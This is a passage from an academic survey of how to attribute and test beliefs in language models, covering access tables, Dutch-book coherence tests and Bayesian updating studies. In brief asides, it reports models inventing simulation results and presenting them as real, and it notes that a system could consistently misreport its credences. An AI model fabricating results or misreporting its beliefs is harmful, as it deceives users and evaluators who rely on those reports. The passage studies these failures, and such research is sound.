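Halpern and Pucella restate a theorem that, for any finite set of sentences, there is an awareness model in which the agent believes exactly those sentences. The theorem allows the agent to have no open worlds, and requiring at least one rules out some combinations, such as believing both p and not p. Even so, if the modeller can choose the list freely, the formal model can fit almost any set of beliefs and so predicts very little.

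An awareness model also can't represent the mismatch over the bet, because the agent has only one list in each world, whether it is answering a question or placing a bet. Egan argues in *Fragmented Models of Belief* that every formal model that uses a single body of beliefs to explain all behaviour has this limitation, even if it allows contradictions. His example comes from David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. In Egan's version, Lewis follows one consistent map on the street and another on the train, rather than behaving as if the town had an impossible layout. The rain system behaves the same way if it gives a high chance of rain whenever someone asks but always bets as if rain were unlikely.

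### Access tables

Two stores of information can have the same content but be useful for different purposes. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, show this with the example of reverse phone books, which list the same entries as an ordinary phone book but sort them by number instead of name. Computer hackers prized these books in the early 1980s. A hacker who had only someone's number could quickly look up the name, then call and use it to win the person's trust. With an ordinary phone book, the hacker would have had to read through hundreds of pages to find the name.

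Human memory works similarly. Elga and Rayo imagine Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack immediately says that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked for the name of the person in 23-H, he can't remember it. We would wrongly predict that he can answer both questions if we said he believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, and neither if we said he doesn't.

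Elga and Rayo describe people like Jack with an access table. Each row lists a type of situation in which the agent has to choose what to say or do, called an elicitation condition, and the information available to the agent in it. Jack's table has the information about 23-H in the row for "given a name, asked for the apartment" but not in the row for "given the apartment, asked for a name".

Conditions can also differ in the kind of action they require. Elga and Rayo cite a patient with brain damage, known as D.F., who could not say how a slot was tilted or show its angle by hand, but could post a card through it without error. Similarly, a cyclist usually begins a right turn by steering left, but most cyclists asked to explain the turn would say they begin by steering right. There is no reason to think they are lying, even though their report conflicts with what they do.

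*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) uses a table with one row for each condition. Each row contains a full set of credences, given by a probability function. In condition c, a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility according to the probability function in row c. If the table has only one row, this is ordinary decision theory.

The rain system could have this table, assuming that it wants money and answers questions honestly:

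| Condition | Credence in rain | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| When asked for a probability | 0.7 | Reports 70% |
| When acting on a $10 bet at even odds | 0.4 | Refuses, because the bet is worth 0.4 × $10 − 0.6 × $10 = −$2 |

The mismatch arises because the system's credence differs between the rows. Each response is rational given the credence in its own row, and neither requires the system to be dishonest or bad at arithmetic. Another system might have the same two credences the other way round, so that it would report 40% and accept the bet. Calling both systems "inconsistent about rain", or listing the two credences without their conditions, would miss this difference. The table also suits tests that use separate contexts, because one table can describe the language model and the conversation the tester copied, while each copy puts the system in a different row.

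The condition sometimes has to specify the kind of behaviour as well as the occasion. Egan adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which a shrewd chess player gives sincere but terrible advice to other players during his own game. His moves and his advice need separate rows although they happen at the same time. A software agent that writes code and describes it in the same response might also need separate rows for the code and the description.

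An agent doesn't necessarily believe whatever is in at least one row, and it can believe something that isn't in every row. Elga and Rayo reject the view that one row is enough, using the example of someone trying to complete "_ _ _ _ M T" in a crossword. The solver knows how to spell "dreamt" but can't think of it. In the row for working on the puzzle without "dreamt" in mind, the credence that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling is low. If one row were enough, the solver would believe both that it is and that it isn't. Requiring every row to agree would also give the wrong answer, because the solver would then not believe that it is.

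Elga and Rayo themselves suggest a view close to dispositionalism, in which we should attribute a belief when the whole table predicts enough of the behaviour people associate with that belief. The crossword solver clearly meets this standard, but a system that always reports rain and always bets against it may be a borderline case.

### How finely to divide the rows

With enough rows, an access table could fit any behaviour. If a system accepts a bet on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday, the tester can add a row for each day. Critics object that such a table lists what the agent does without explaining it. Egan takes the objection seriously, since some possible pattern of behaviour ought to show that a given set of beliefs doesn't explain what the agent does.

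Elga and Rayo reply that the rows should be fine enough to account for as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically. They don't require the rows to correspond to real divisions in the agent's mind, as others would, because they want to say that two creatures can have the same information even if their minds work in completely different ways. Their table therefore doesn't explain what causes the rows to differ.

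The two-row table for the rain system is more than a list because it predicts choices that the tester hasn't yet seen. If the system's credence in rain is 0.4 when it acts, it should accept a bet that risks $10 once the prize for rain exceeds $15, since 0.4 × $15 = 0.6 × $10. It should also accept an even $10 bet on dry weather, which is worth $2 on average. If it does both, one row accounts for several choices. If every bet requires a new row with a different credence, the table is only a list, as the critics say.

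The bet on dry weather also tests the rival explanation that the system has a credence of 0.7 in both rows but is very averse to losses. If that were true, the system would refuse this bet too. Elga and Rayo let both the credences and the utility function vary from row to row, which makes the table more realistic but also easier to fit to any behaviour. A tester who lets both vary needs many more choices to distinguish differences in credence from differences in utility.

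Elga and Rayo give no formula for the right number of rows. A language model may answer each rewording of a question differently, so in practice the table could need a row for every wording. A short table can represent the answers if they differ in a regular way, for example between requests for a number and requests for a decision. If they vary without any pattern, an access table is not a suitable model.

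### Coherence within a row

Dividing beliefs into rows doesn't by itself remove logical omniscience, because an ordinary probability function gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Elga and Rayo give the example of Dr Watson, who has seconds to solve a hard logic puzzle before a bomb goes off and learns that the answer is on a note nearby. He should obviously read the note. But if his credences obey the usual laws of probability, he is already certain of the answer and would gain nothing by reading it.

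Requiring credences to respect only obvious entailments can also force them to respect entailments that are not obvious. To respect an entailment from A to B, a credence function must assign A no higher a credence than B. If A obviously entails B, and B obviously entails C, then the credence in A can't be higher than the credence in C, even if it is far from obvious that A entails C. A long proof can consist entirely of obvious steps, so a single credence function that respects every step also respects the entailment from the premises to the conclusion.

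Elga and Rayo's solution is to spread the logical information across the table. In each row, the credences must obey the laws of probability only for sentences that are salient in that condition, meaning that the agent is attending to them, and for simple combinations of those sentences. They call this local coherence. If "It will rain" and "It will be windy" are salient, the row must satisfy:

P(not rain) = 1 − P(rain)

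P(rain or wind) = P(rain) + P(wind) − P(rain and wind)

P(rain and wind) ≤ P(rain), and likewise for wind

If a system has credences of 0.7 for rain, 0.5 for wind and 0.4 for both, the laws of probability require its credence for at least one of them to be 0.8. But a long sentence equivalent to "rain or wind" can have a different credence, as long as its parts aren't salient. To allow this, Elga and Rayo include possible worlds in which words like "and" and "or" don't have their usual meanings. Local coherence separates rows that obey the laws from rows that break them, but doesn't measure how badly a row breaks them.

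Agents can learn by directing their attention. Suppose someone offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about sun and wind is true. The sentence contradicts itself, but Watson doesn't see this at first. As he attends to one part after another, each step makes a little more logical information available in every row, until his credence in the sentence is 0 and he declines the bet. Written reasoning might do something similar for a language model, since each step becomes part of its context. But it isn't clear what it means for a sentence to be salient to a language model, which processes its context as a whole. A tester could start by treating only the sentences in the prompt as salient.

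Local coherence can still be too strict. It requires someone who attends to "The card is an ace" and "The card is a heart" to give "an ace or a heart" a probability of exactly 16/52. Elga and Rayo concede that a sensible card player might get this wrong, and say that a realistic standard of what is obvious would probably be too messy to state in a formula.

Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, raise a deeper objection, which *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* develops with an example. Suppose an agent in one condition can see that a first sentence entails a second, and that the second entails a third. The probability function in the access table's row for that condition must respect both entailments, so it also respects the entailment from the first sentence to the third. The table then predicts that the agent can see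 this connection in that condition too, but a real agent might miss it. A single row therefore has the same problem that Elga and Rayo found with a single credence function.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* proposes that limits on computation explain such failures. It describes a machine that tries to transform one formula into another by applying a rule of inference, and stops when its time runs out. The machine has time to get from one formula to a second, or from the second to a third, but not from the first to the third. This explanation doesn't require dividing the machine's beliefs into separate sets.

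Schwarz makes a similar criticism of fragmentation, the general name for dividing beliefs in this way. Fragmentation seems more promising to Schwarz than allowing impossible worlds, because it treats the chess player's mistake as a failure to use information rather than a lack of it. But people can typically combine two or three relevant facts and fail when they need seven or eight, and Schwarz knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. An agent may also store information in a form that is hard to convert into the form a task requires. Schwarz suspects that some failures may depend on details of the agent's mind that can't be described simply in terms of beliefs.

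This criticism has limited force when a system reports 70% and refuses an even bet, because a single short calculation shows that a credence of 0.7 favours accepting. It matters more when an action depends on a long chain of reasoning. A tester can check whether limited computation causes a mismatch by holding the reported belief fixed and varying the number of steps between it and the decision. If the mismatch appears only when there are many steps, limited computation is the better explanation, and a separate row for each number of steps would list the failures without explaining them.

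## Checking stated probabilities against one another

Before comparing a system's reports with its actions, a tester can compare the reports with one another. If a system gives rain a probability of 70% and no rain a probability of 50%, the tester can see that they add up to more than 100% without offering a bet or waiting for the weather. Conflicts among many related answers are harder to spot. The standard method for finding them treats each stated probability as the price of a bet.

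### Bets that win whatever happens

Suppose a contract pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. An agent that believes rain has a probability of 0.6, and cares only about expected money, should be willing to buy or sell the contract for $0.60. A Dutch book is a set of bets at the agent's stated odds that loses the agent money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of stated probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if it is coherent, meaning that some probability distribution over the possible outcomes gives every number in the set.

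In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews stresses that the theorem works in both directions: a Dutch book is possible if and only if the answers are incoherent. Finding one therefore proves that the answers are incoherent. If none exists, Andrews notes, no other test of coherence could find a fault in the same answers.

If a system assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, a bettor can sell it half a contract on each, for a total stake of one unit. A full contract pays 1 unit if its outcome occurs. The system pays 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 and gets back 0.5, because exactly one of the two contracts pays out. The bettor therefore gains 0.1 per unit staked, whether or not it rains.

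This gain equals the distance from the system's answers to the nearest coherent ones, where distance means the largest change to any single answer. The answers add up to 1.2 and should add up to 1, so at least one has to change by 0.1 or more, and changing both to 0.5 is enough. The bettor can't guarantee a gain of more than 0.1 per unit staked. If the chance of rain really is 0.5, each contract's price is wrong by 0.1, so no combination of bets has an expected gain above 0.1 per unit staked, and a guaranteed gain can't exceed the expected one.

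Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculate the guaranteed profit for any finite set of events. Let p_i be the stated probability of event i, and let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses a stake b_i on each event, with a negative stake for a bet against it. The largest guaranteed profit is:

L = max over b of [min over j of Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i)], subject to Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1

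This is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. By a standard duality argument, the same L is the distance to coherence:

L = min over π of [max over i of |Σ_j M_ij π_j − p_i|]

π is a probability distribution over the outcomes, so Σ_j M_ij π_j is the probability of event i under π. L is 0 exactly when the answers are coherent. Adding events to the set can raise L but never lower it, so two values of L are comparable only if they come from the same events.

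### A test on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar applied this to 15 language models and 100 stock-days, each one stock on one date between August and December 2025. The models received the stock's returns for the previous 60 trading days, divided by their standard deviation, but not the stock's name. They had to forecast the next day's return, z, on the same scale. Cut-offs at −1, 0 and 1 divide the possible returns into four ranges, and combining these gives 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. The researchers asked each question in a separate session and told the model it was a forecaster. Andrews recommends fixing a role like this, because it isn't clear that a model's answers in different roles ought to agree.

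In one particularly incoherent set of answers, the model gave these probabilities:

- 0.4000 that z would be between −1 and 0
- 0.3833 that z would be between 0 and 1
- 0.8167 that z would be between −1 and 1

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so the third probability should equal the sum of the first two, 0.7833, but it is 0.0334 higher. A bettor can buy a third of a contract on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sell a third of a contract on the wide range for 0.2722. Whatever the return is, the payouts cancel and the bettor keeps 0.01113. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.01113 each and lowering the third by the same amount would make them consistent.

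Average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002067 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. The larger figure is about what a bettor could make from a system that assigned a probability of 0.7 to both an event and its negation. Even the smaller one is too large to come from rounding, which could add at most 0.00005. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.1966 and 0.2157, perhaps because daily stock returns are so hard to forecast. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91). Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed in coherence by more than chance would readily explain, but only 32 differed that much in accuracy.

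Most of the further experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. To study the effect of logical links, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions, four about the ranges for one stock and four about combinations of ranges for two stocks. In "linked" sets, the four combinations together made up one of the single-stock ranges, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. "Dispersed" sets did not have this constraint. Guaranteed profit was 0.00097 higher in the linked sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison across two days instead of two stocks. These increases are substantial relative to the model's baseline of about 0.002. The model need not have answered any single question worse to produce them, since a linked set has one more equation to satisfy.

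Irrelevant context had a larger effect. The experimenters added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the seven notes made the answers less coherent, some by an order of magnitude. One of the two most harmful notes mentioned a gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%". A note like this may pull every answer towards 70%, including the answers for an event and its negation, which can't both be that likely.

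When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost disappeared, so it can evidently give consistent answers when related questions appear together. Andrews and Sarkar therefore describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not match its beliefs.

### Modelling an agent whose answers are incoherent

No set of coherent credences can match incoherent answers exactly, so a tester who wants to predict the system's other answers or its decisions needs a model that allows for the mismatch.

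A system that gives incoherent probabilities may still have coherent credences, with its answers departing from them at random. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, proposed an explanation of this general kind after finding that models broke the laws of probability in some of the same systematic ways as people. They drew on the Bayesian Sampler, a theory that people estimate a probability by mentally sampling a few cases from a coherent distribution, then adjust the result towards the middle because the sample is small. If an event has probability p, the proportion of n independent cases in which it happens has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which is largest when p is 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Zhu and Griffiths found a similar inverted-U shape in the variance of language models' answers when they asked about the same event repeatedly.

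If the noise is purely random, averaging many answers should remove it. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little for GPT-OSS-120B, because it gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. But noise may also come from a question's wording, which repeating the same prompt can't reveal.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests whether a model's stated probabilities obey the law of total probability. Suppose a model thinks that a news source is careful with probability 0.6, and that a claim from it is true with probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. The model should then give the claim a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate call and measured the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A direct answer of 0.6 would give a gap of about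 −0.44. Potash also asked some of the questions in three different wordings to see how much of the gap changed with the wording and how much persisted.

The two most coherent of the seven models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average gaps of less than 2 percentage points. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had average gaps of 0.26 in log-odds, but apparently for different reasons. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, and the part that persisted across wordings was 0.11 (95% interval 0 to 0.25). Gemini's persistent part was 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40), so rewording the questions would not make its answers agree. The intervals overlap, so the contrast is tentative, but a coherent state plus noise looks like a reasonable model of GLM and a poor one of Gemini.

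A tester can also use the distance from coherence without assuming what caused it. If the distance is 0.1, each of the nearest coherent sets of credences is within 0.1 of every stated number. A system that gives rain a probability of 0.7 then has a credence of at least 0.6 in all of these sets, so it should accept an even bet on rain if it wants money and doesn't mind risk. If it says 0.55, it should accept the bet according to some sets and refuse it according to others, so the method makes no prediction. The method also doesn't predict which answers will be wrong next time, or whether they will be too high or too low.

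A third approach is to attribute several coherent states to the system, such as one for each context, as in an access table whose rows are each coherent. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) report evidence that fits this approach in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They asked three models related questions about future events. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and probability rule had more than half of its sets of answers allow a Dutch book. When they asked all the questions in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation shared across conversations.

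On this account, two conversations that begin with different questions could each be coherent but disagree with each other. We would also expect a decision to fit the probabilities stated in the same conversation better than those stated in another. But a model can fit its later answers to its earlier ones, so the answers in a conversation could be coherent even if only the first reflected a credence.

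Several coherent states might also compete within one context. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, gives an example with two events, A and B, that can't both happen. The model divides its probability among three hypotheses, each of which is coherent:

| Hypothesis | Probability of the hypothesis | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
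| P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model's most probable answers are 30% for A and 40% for B, both from P1. Its most probable answer for "A or B" is also 30%, because P2 and P3 agree on that figure. Since A and B can't both happen, the answer should be 70% to match the other two. If the model buys $100 bets on A and B at these prices and sells one on "A or B", it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses and give 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which are coherent.

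Under this model, the errors will persist if the software always picks the most probable answer. If it samples instead, single answers will be erratic, but their averages will approach the coherent 21%, 25% and 46%. Goldstein concludes that systems that choose words by probability can't be ideally rational, however large they become. The argument requires every hypothesis to have a probability below one half. That seems doubtful for GPT-OSS-120B, which nearly always repeated the same answer. A system that worked out the average before answering could also put most of its probability on 21%. GPT-OSS-120B's answers were still incoherent, so its errors probably have some other source.

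### Do coherence norms apply to language models?

A Dutch book counts against a system only if the system ought to be coherent. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of a standard that applies to them, while a toaster is arational because it isn't subject to any such standard.

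The argument for calling language models arational starts with their training. A model trained only to predict text has to match what people write, and people contradict one another. It may give "yes" a high probability both when asked whether a claim is true and when asked whether it is false, because that best fits the text. Making the model coherent could then make it worse at predicting text. People, however, learn about a world that contains no contradictions, so their beliefs should be consistent.

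*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) adds a mathematical reason not to expect the probabilities a model assigns to sentences to be coherent. The probability that a claim is true and the probability that it is false must add up to 1. But a model's probabilities for all the strings it could write also add up to 1, so the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to less than 1 if any other string has a nonzero probability.

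Hofweber and colleagues avoid this problem by defining credence from the answers to a single question. Pal and colleagues did much the same with T and F, but Hofweber and colleagues count every way of saying yes or no and ignore other strings. Their definition doesn't force the credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1, so checking whether they do is still a real test.

They accept that a model trained only to predict text is generally arational, but argue that further training can change this. If developers reward truthful answers, the model's internal states acquire the function of being true, and coherence serves that function. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth however things turn out. In the example with 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52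 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.50 in either case. An agent that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent even if it never bets.

This argument is persuasive if training gives a model that aim. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and that the same model first learned from contradictory text, so an incoherent answer might be a failure of rationality or a success at matching the data. To tell these apart, they propose training models from scratch on text with a known amount of contradiction. In their early results, the model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was. They think this largely supports the view that the norms have some effect, but a model that had only learned its data would presumably do the same.

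A tester can use the results without settling this dispute. Even if no norm applies, a Dutch book means that no single set of coherent credences matches all the answers, and a user who treats those answers as betting prices can lose money.

### Coherent answers that may not be beliefs

A system could give rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.3, pass the coherence test, and still refuse an even bet on rain. Andrews points out that a model can have coherent probabilities and consistent preferences but fail to combine them when it chooses. A forecaster can also be coherent without good evidence, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

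A model's stated probabilities might not express credences. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) find it plausible but unproven that language models have credences, and doubt that current methods would measure them. Sampling many answers to the same question would reveal a credence only if the spread of answers reflected the model's confidence. But a user can change the spread by adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is, without changing anything the model has learned. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training might be the right one, but they know of no mechanism that guarantees the answers would reflect a credence even then.

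Imitation could also produce coherent numbers. A model that has read many forecasts could learn that "70% chance of rain" goes with "30% chance of no rain" without having any credence about tomorrow's weather. The test would also miss a system that misreports its credences consistently. A system with a credence of 0.4 in rain could report 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for no rain, and no bettor could make a guaranteed profit from the two answers. Hofweber and colleagues limit their definition of credence to what a model's answers reveal, and say that the definition fails for a model that can answer contrary to its beliefs.

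## Checking how stated beliefs change with new evidence

A system's probabilities can be coherent both before and after it receives new evidence, yet change by the wrong amount. Suppose a system gives rain a 20% chance, then raises the figure to 70% when it is told that the sky has turned dark. Neither number breaks the laws of probability by itself, so a tester needs a theory of how beliefs should respond to evidence to judge the change. The standard theory is Bayes' rule for credences and the AGM theory for beliefs that a system either holds or doesn't hold. AGM is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who developed it in the 1980s.

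### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the credence a system should have after an observation, called the posterior. It needs the credence beforehand, called the prior, and two likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the observation if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Say the system gives dark clouds a probability of 0.9 on a day when it will rain and 0.3 on a day when it won't. With a prior of 0.2, and with the vertical bar meaning "given":

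P(rain | clouds) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

By the system's own figures, a stated posterior of 0.7 is too high. The prior odds of rain are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and clouds are three times as probable with rain as without it, so the odds should triple to 0.75. A credence of 0.7 means odds of about 2.33, which would require clouds to be more than nine times as probable with rain as without it.

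The comparison doesn't show which number is wrong. The posterior of 0.7 would be right if the prior were about 0.44, or if the probability of dark clouds on a dry day were about 0.1. A system that ignored its prior by treating rain and no rain as equally likely would get 0.75, so ignoring the prior is one plausible explanation.

A tester can narrow this down by asking the hypothetical question, "If the sky turned dark, how likely would rain be?" Under Bayes' rule, the system should answer 0.43 and adopt that credence once it learns that the sky has turned dark. If it answers 0.43 to the hypothetical question but says 0.7 once it has that evidence, it can do the calculation but doesn't apply it to evidence it receives.

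The order of the questions matters too. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) used GPT-4o and Claude to repeat an experiment on how people judge someone's occupation after learning who performed a surgery, and question order substantially changed the stated posteriors, especially those of the models. The models also gave such extreme likelihoods that Claude's posterior should have been 1.00. With these likelihoods, almost any prior leads to the same posterior, so the experiment is a weak test of whether a model uses its prior. Moderate likelihoods, such as 0.9 and 0.3, make a better test.

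Hofweber and colleagues doubt that Bayes' rule is a norm for language models, because it isn't clear what counts as evidence for them. People get evidence by perceiving the world or hearing from others, while a model only receives text. This objection seems weaker for a software agent that runs an experiment and reads the result. As with Dutch books, comparing changes in a model's stated beliefs with Bayes' rule is useful whether or not the norm applies.

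### Predictable changes of mind

If a forecaster expects to be more confident of rain tomorrow than today, whatever tomorrow's evidence, they already have a reason to be more confident now. Bayes' rule implies a precise version of this idea, known as the martingale condition:

average of C₁(rain) = C₀(rain)

C₀ is the present credence and C₁ is the credence after the next observation. The average weights each possible observation by the probability the system now gives it. In the example, the system gives dark clouds a probability of 0.42, and seeing them should raise its credence to 0.43. The probability of no dark clouds is 0.58, and seeing none should lower its credence to 0.02/0.58, or about 0.034. The average is 0.42 × 0.43 + 0.58 × 0.034 ≈ 0.2, which is the prior.

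A system that says 0.7 after seeing clouds fails no matter what it would say about a clear sky, because the cloudy case alone contributes 0.42 × 0.7 = 0.294 to the average, which is already more than 0.2.

For a single observation, this is the law of total probability that Potash tested, applied to a system's future credences. Yamin and colleagues include a similar check in their tests of decisions, but point out that someone can truthfully report beliefs that fail it. Passing doesn't show much by itself either, since a system that never changes its mind would pass.

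Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used the condition to test language models on simple artificial data and found violations. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly, with each answer added to the context for the next. These answers contain no outside information about the question, so the probability of each option, averaged over many runs, should be the same at the tenth answer as at the first. Instead, the averages shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

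Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a stable belief that it fails to access at the start. This is hard to accept when the model gets no help, given its accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, probabilities estimated from these long runs gave the right answer 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model answered once in the usual way. When the prompt included five answers sampled beforehand in the usual way, the drift decreased and accuracy returned to 78%, but the calibration error rose from 0.127 to 0.197. Training the model further, with a reward for making its early probabilities match its later ones, reduced the drift more. Kim and colleagues stress that the martingale condition is necessary for Bayesian belief but doesn't guarantee good calibration.

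### How closely models follow the rule

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured updates over a much wider range of subjects. In one of their ten categories, the text says that the speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers "social observers". For two alternatives A and B, they calculated two quantities from the probabilities the model gave to these phrases:

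expected update = ln [P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)]

observed update = ln [P(A | evidence) / P(B | evidence)] − ln [P(A) / P(B)]

Under Bayes' rule, the expected and observed updates are equal. In the rain example, the expected update is ln 3, or about 1.10, while the observed update is about 2.23. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates across all 6,460 cases.

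The coefficient ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model, with 0.14 billion weights, to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with nearly 15 billion. It rose with the logarithm of model size across the five families (a correlation of 0.91). But the coefficient is itself a correlation and ignores scale, so a model that always updated a third as much as it should would have a perfect coefficient. Every model updated too little. In the smallest and largest models of each family, the observed update averaged only 0.30 to 0.48 for an expected update of 1.

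Imran and colleagues don't know why, but suspect it is related to the evidence phrases being much less probable as text than the names. That points to a weakness in the measure, because the probability that someone would write "I prefer reading social observers" depends on how people phrase things as well as on what they like to read. The models were trained only to predict text, so the results may not carry over to the assistants people use.

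Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Their measure, the information processing gap, is the deviation from the Bayesian update. As Filbry and colleagues describe the method, it takes the model's own stated prior and likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses, combines them by Bayes' rule, and calculates how far the stated posterior is from the result. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With stated credences q and Bayesian credences p, one common form of it is the sum of q × ln(q/p) over the hypotheses. For the rain system this gives:

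0.7 × ln(0.7/0.43) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.57) ≈ 0.15

Some of the methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb the model had learned. Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often performed better on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' stated probabilities describe the world badly. Suppose the system says that dark clouds appear on 30% of dry days, but the true figure is 10%. The correct posterior is then 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. The system's direct answer of 0.7 is very close to this, while the answer calculated from its own likelihoods is wrong.

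*From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) makes the same point about the mathematics behind such measures. They track coherence with the prior and likelihood, which may be far from the truth. A large gap may therefore be a reason to distrust the likelihoods rather than the posterior.

Filbry and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their ProteinWorld test, where a model had to identify one of eight fictional protein classes by choosing experiments and updating its credences after each result. The prompt gave the prior and the likelihoods for each class, which fixed the correct posterior. In a second test, a game of Twenty Questions about animals, they compared the model's posterior with one calculated from the model's own likelihoods. In both tests, they also ran an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments or questions.

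Without written reasoning, all five open models drifted far from the correct posteriors after a few observations. By the end, they gave the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than the ideal agent did. With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent. Their remaining mistakes were arithmetic slips. Results on Twenty Questions also improved, but by less.

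In a harder version, no formula gave the likelihoods, so the model had to estimate them by simulation. Models recognised this, but when they couldn't run code, they sometimes made up simulation results and presented them as real. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the ideal agent.

### Whether capability explains the differences

Results seem to conflict on whether better models update their beliefs better. Imran and colleagues found that updating improved steadily with model size. They note that Lukas Fluri and colleagues found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in 2023, and suggest that the earlier study's measure, which was based on the size of errors, penalised models for making confident predictions.

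Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, also found that size alone didn't make a model's beliefs more consistent. They tested whether beliefs stay consistent as the context grows. Every option in their multiple-choice questions is correct, so skill at the task doesn't distort the result. Extra training on code and mathematics improved consistency, but the models with this training also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that a model can have consistent beliefs without giving answers that look consistent, or the reverse.

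A conversation can look consistent while the belief behind it changes. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a version of Twenty Questions in which the model secretly picks the target and the user guesses. If the model starts with a dog and has said only that the target is a mammal and a common pet, it could switch to a cat without contradicting any answer. No new evidence would have prompted the switch, and someone reading the conversation couldn't detect it.

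The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Imran and colleagues' coefficient is higher when a model's stated belief moves in the right direction by a roughly proportional amount, while Filbry and colleagues required the exact posterior. Capability matters in both, but model size is a poor measure of it. In Filbry and colleagues' tests, the same model performed badly without reasoning and well with it.

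If a system reasons at length when someone asks for a probability but acts without reasoning, its reports may follow Bayes' rule much more closely than its actions do.

### Choosing which belief to give up

Bayes' rule can't help a system that learns something it had completely ruled out, because a prior of 0 stays at 0 whatever the likelihoods. The AGM theory covers this case. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, which includes everything that follows logically from them, and describes three operations on the set:

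- Expansion, K + p, adds p and its consequences.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it.
- Revision, K * p, adds p while keeping the set consistent.

Revising a set of beliefs to include p is equivalent to first removing "not p" and then adding p. Revision must satisfy six basic postulates, and two more cover revision by two sentences joined with "and".

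| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Closure | K * p includes everything that follows logically from it |
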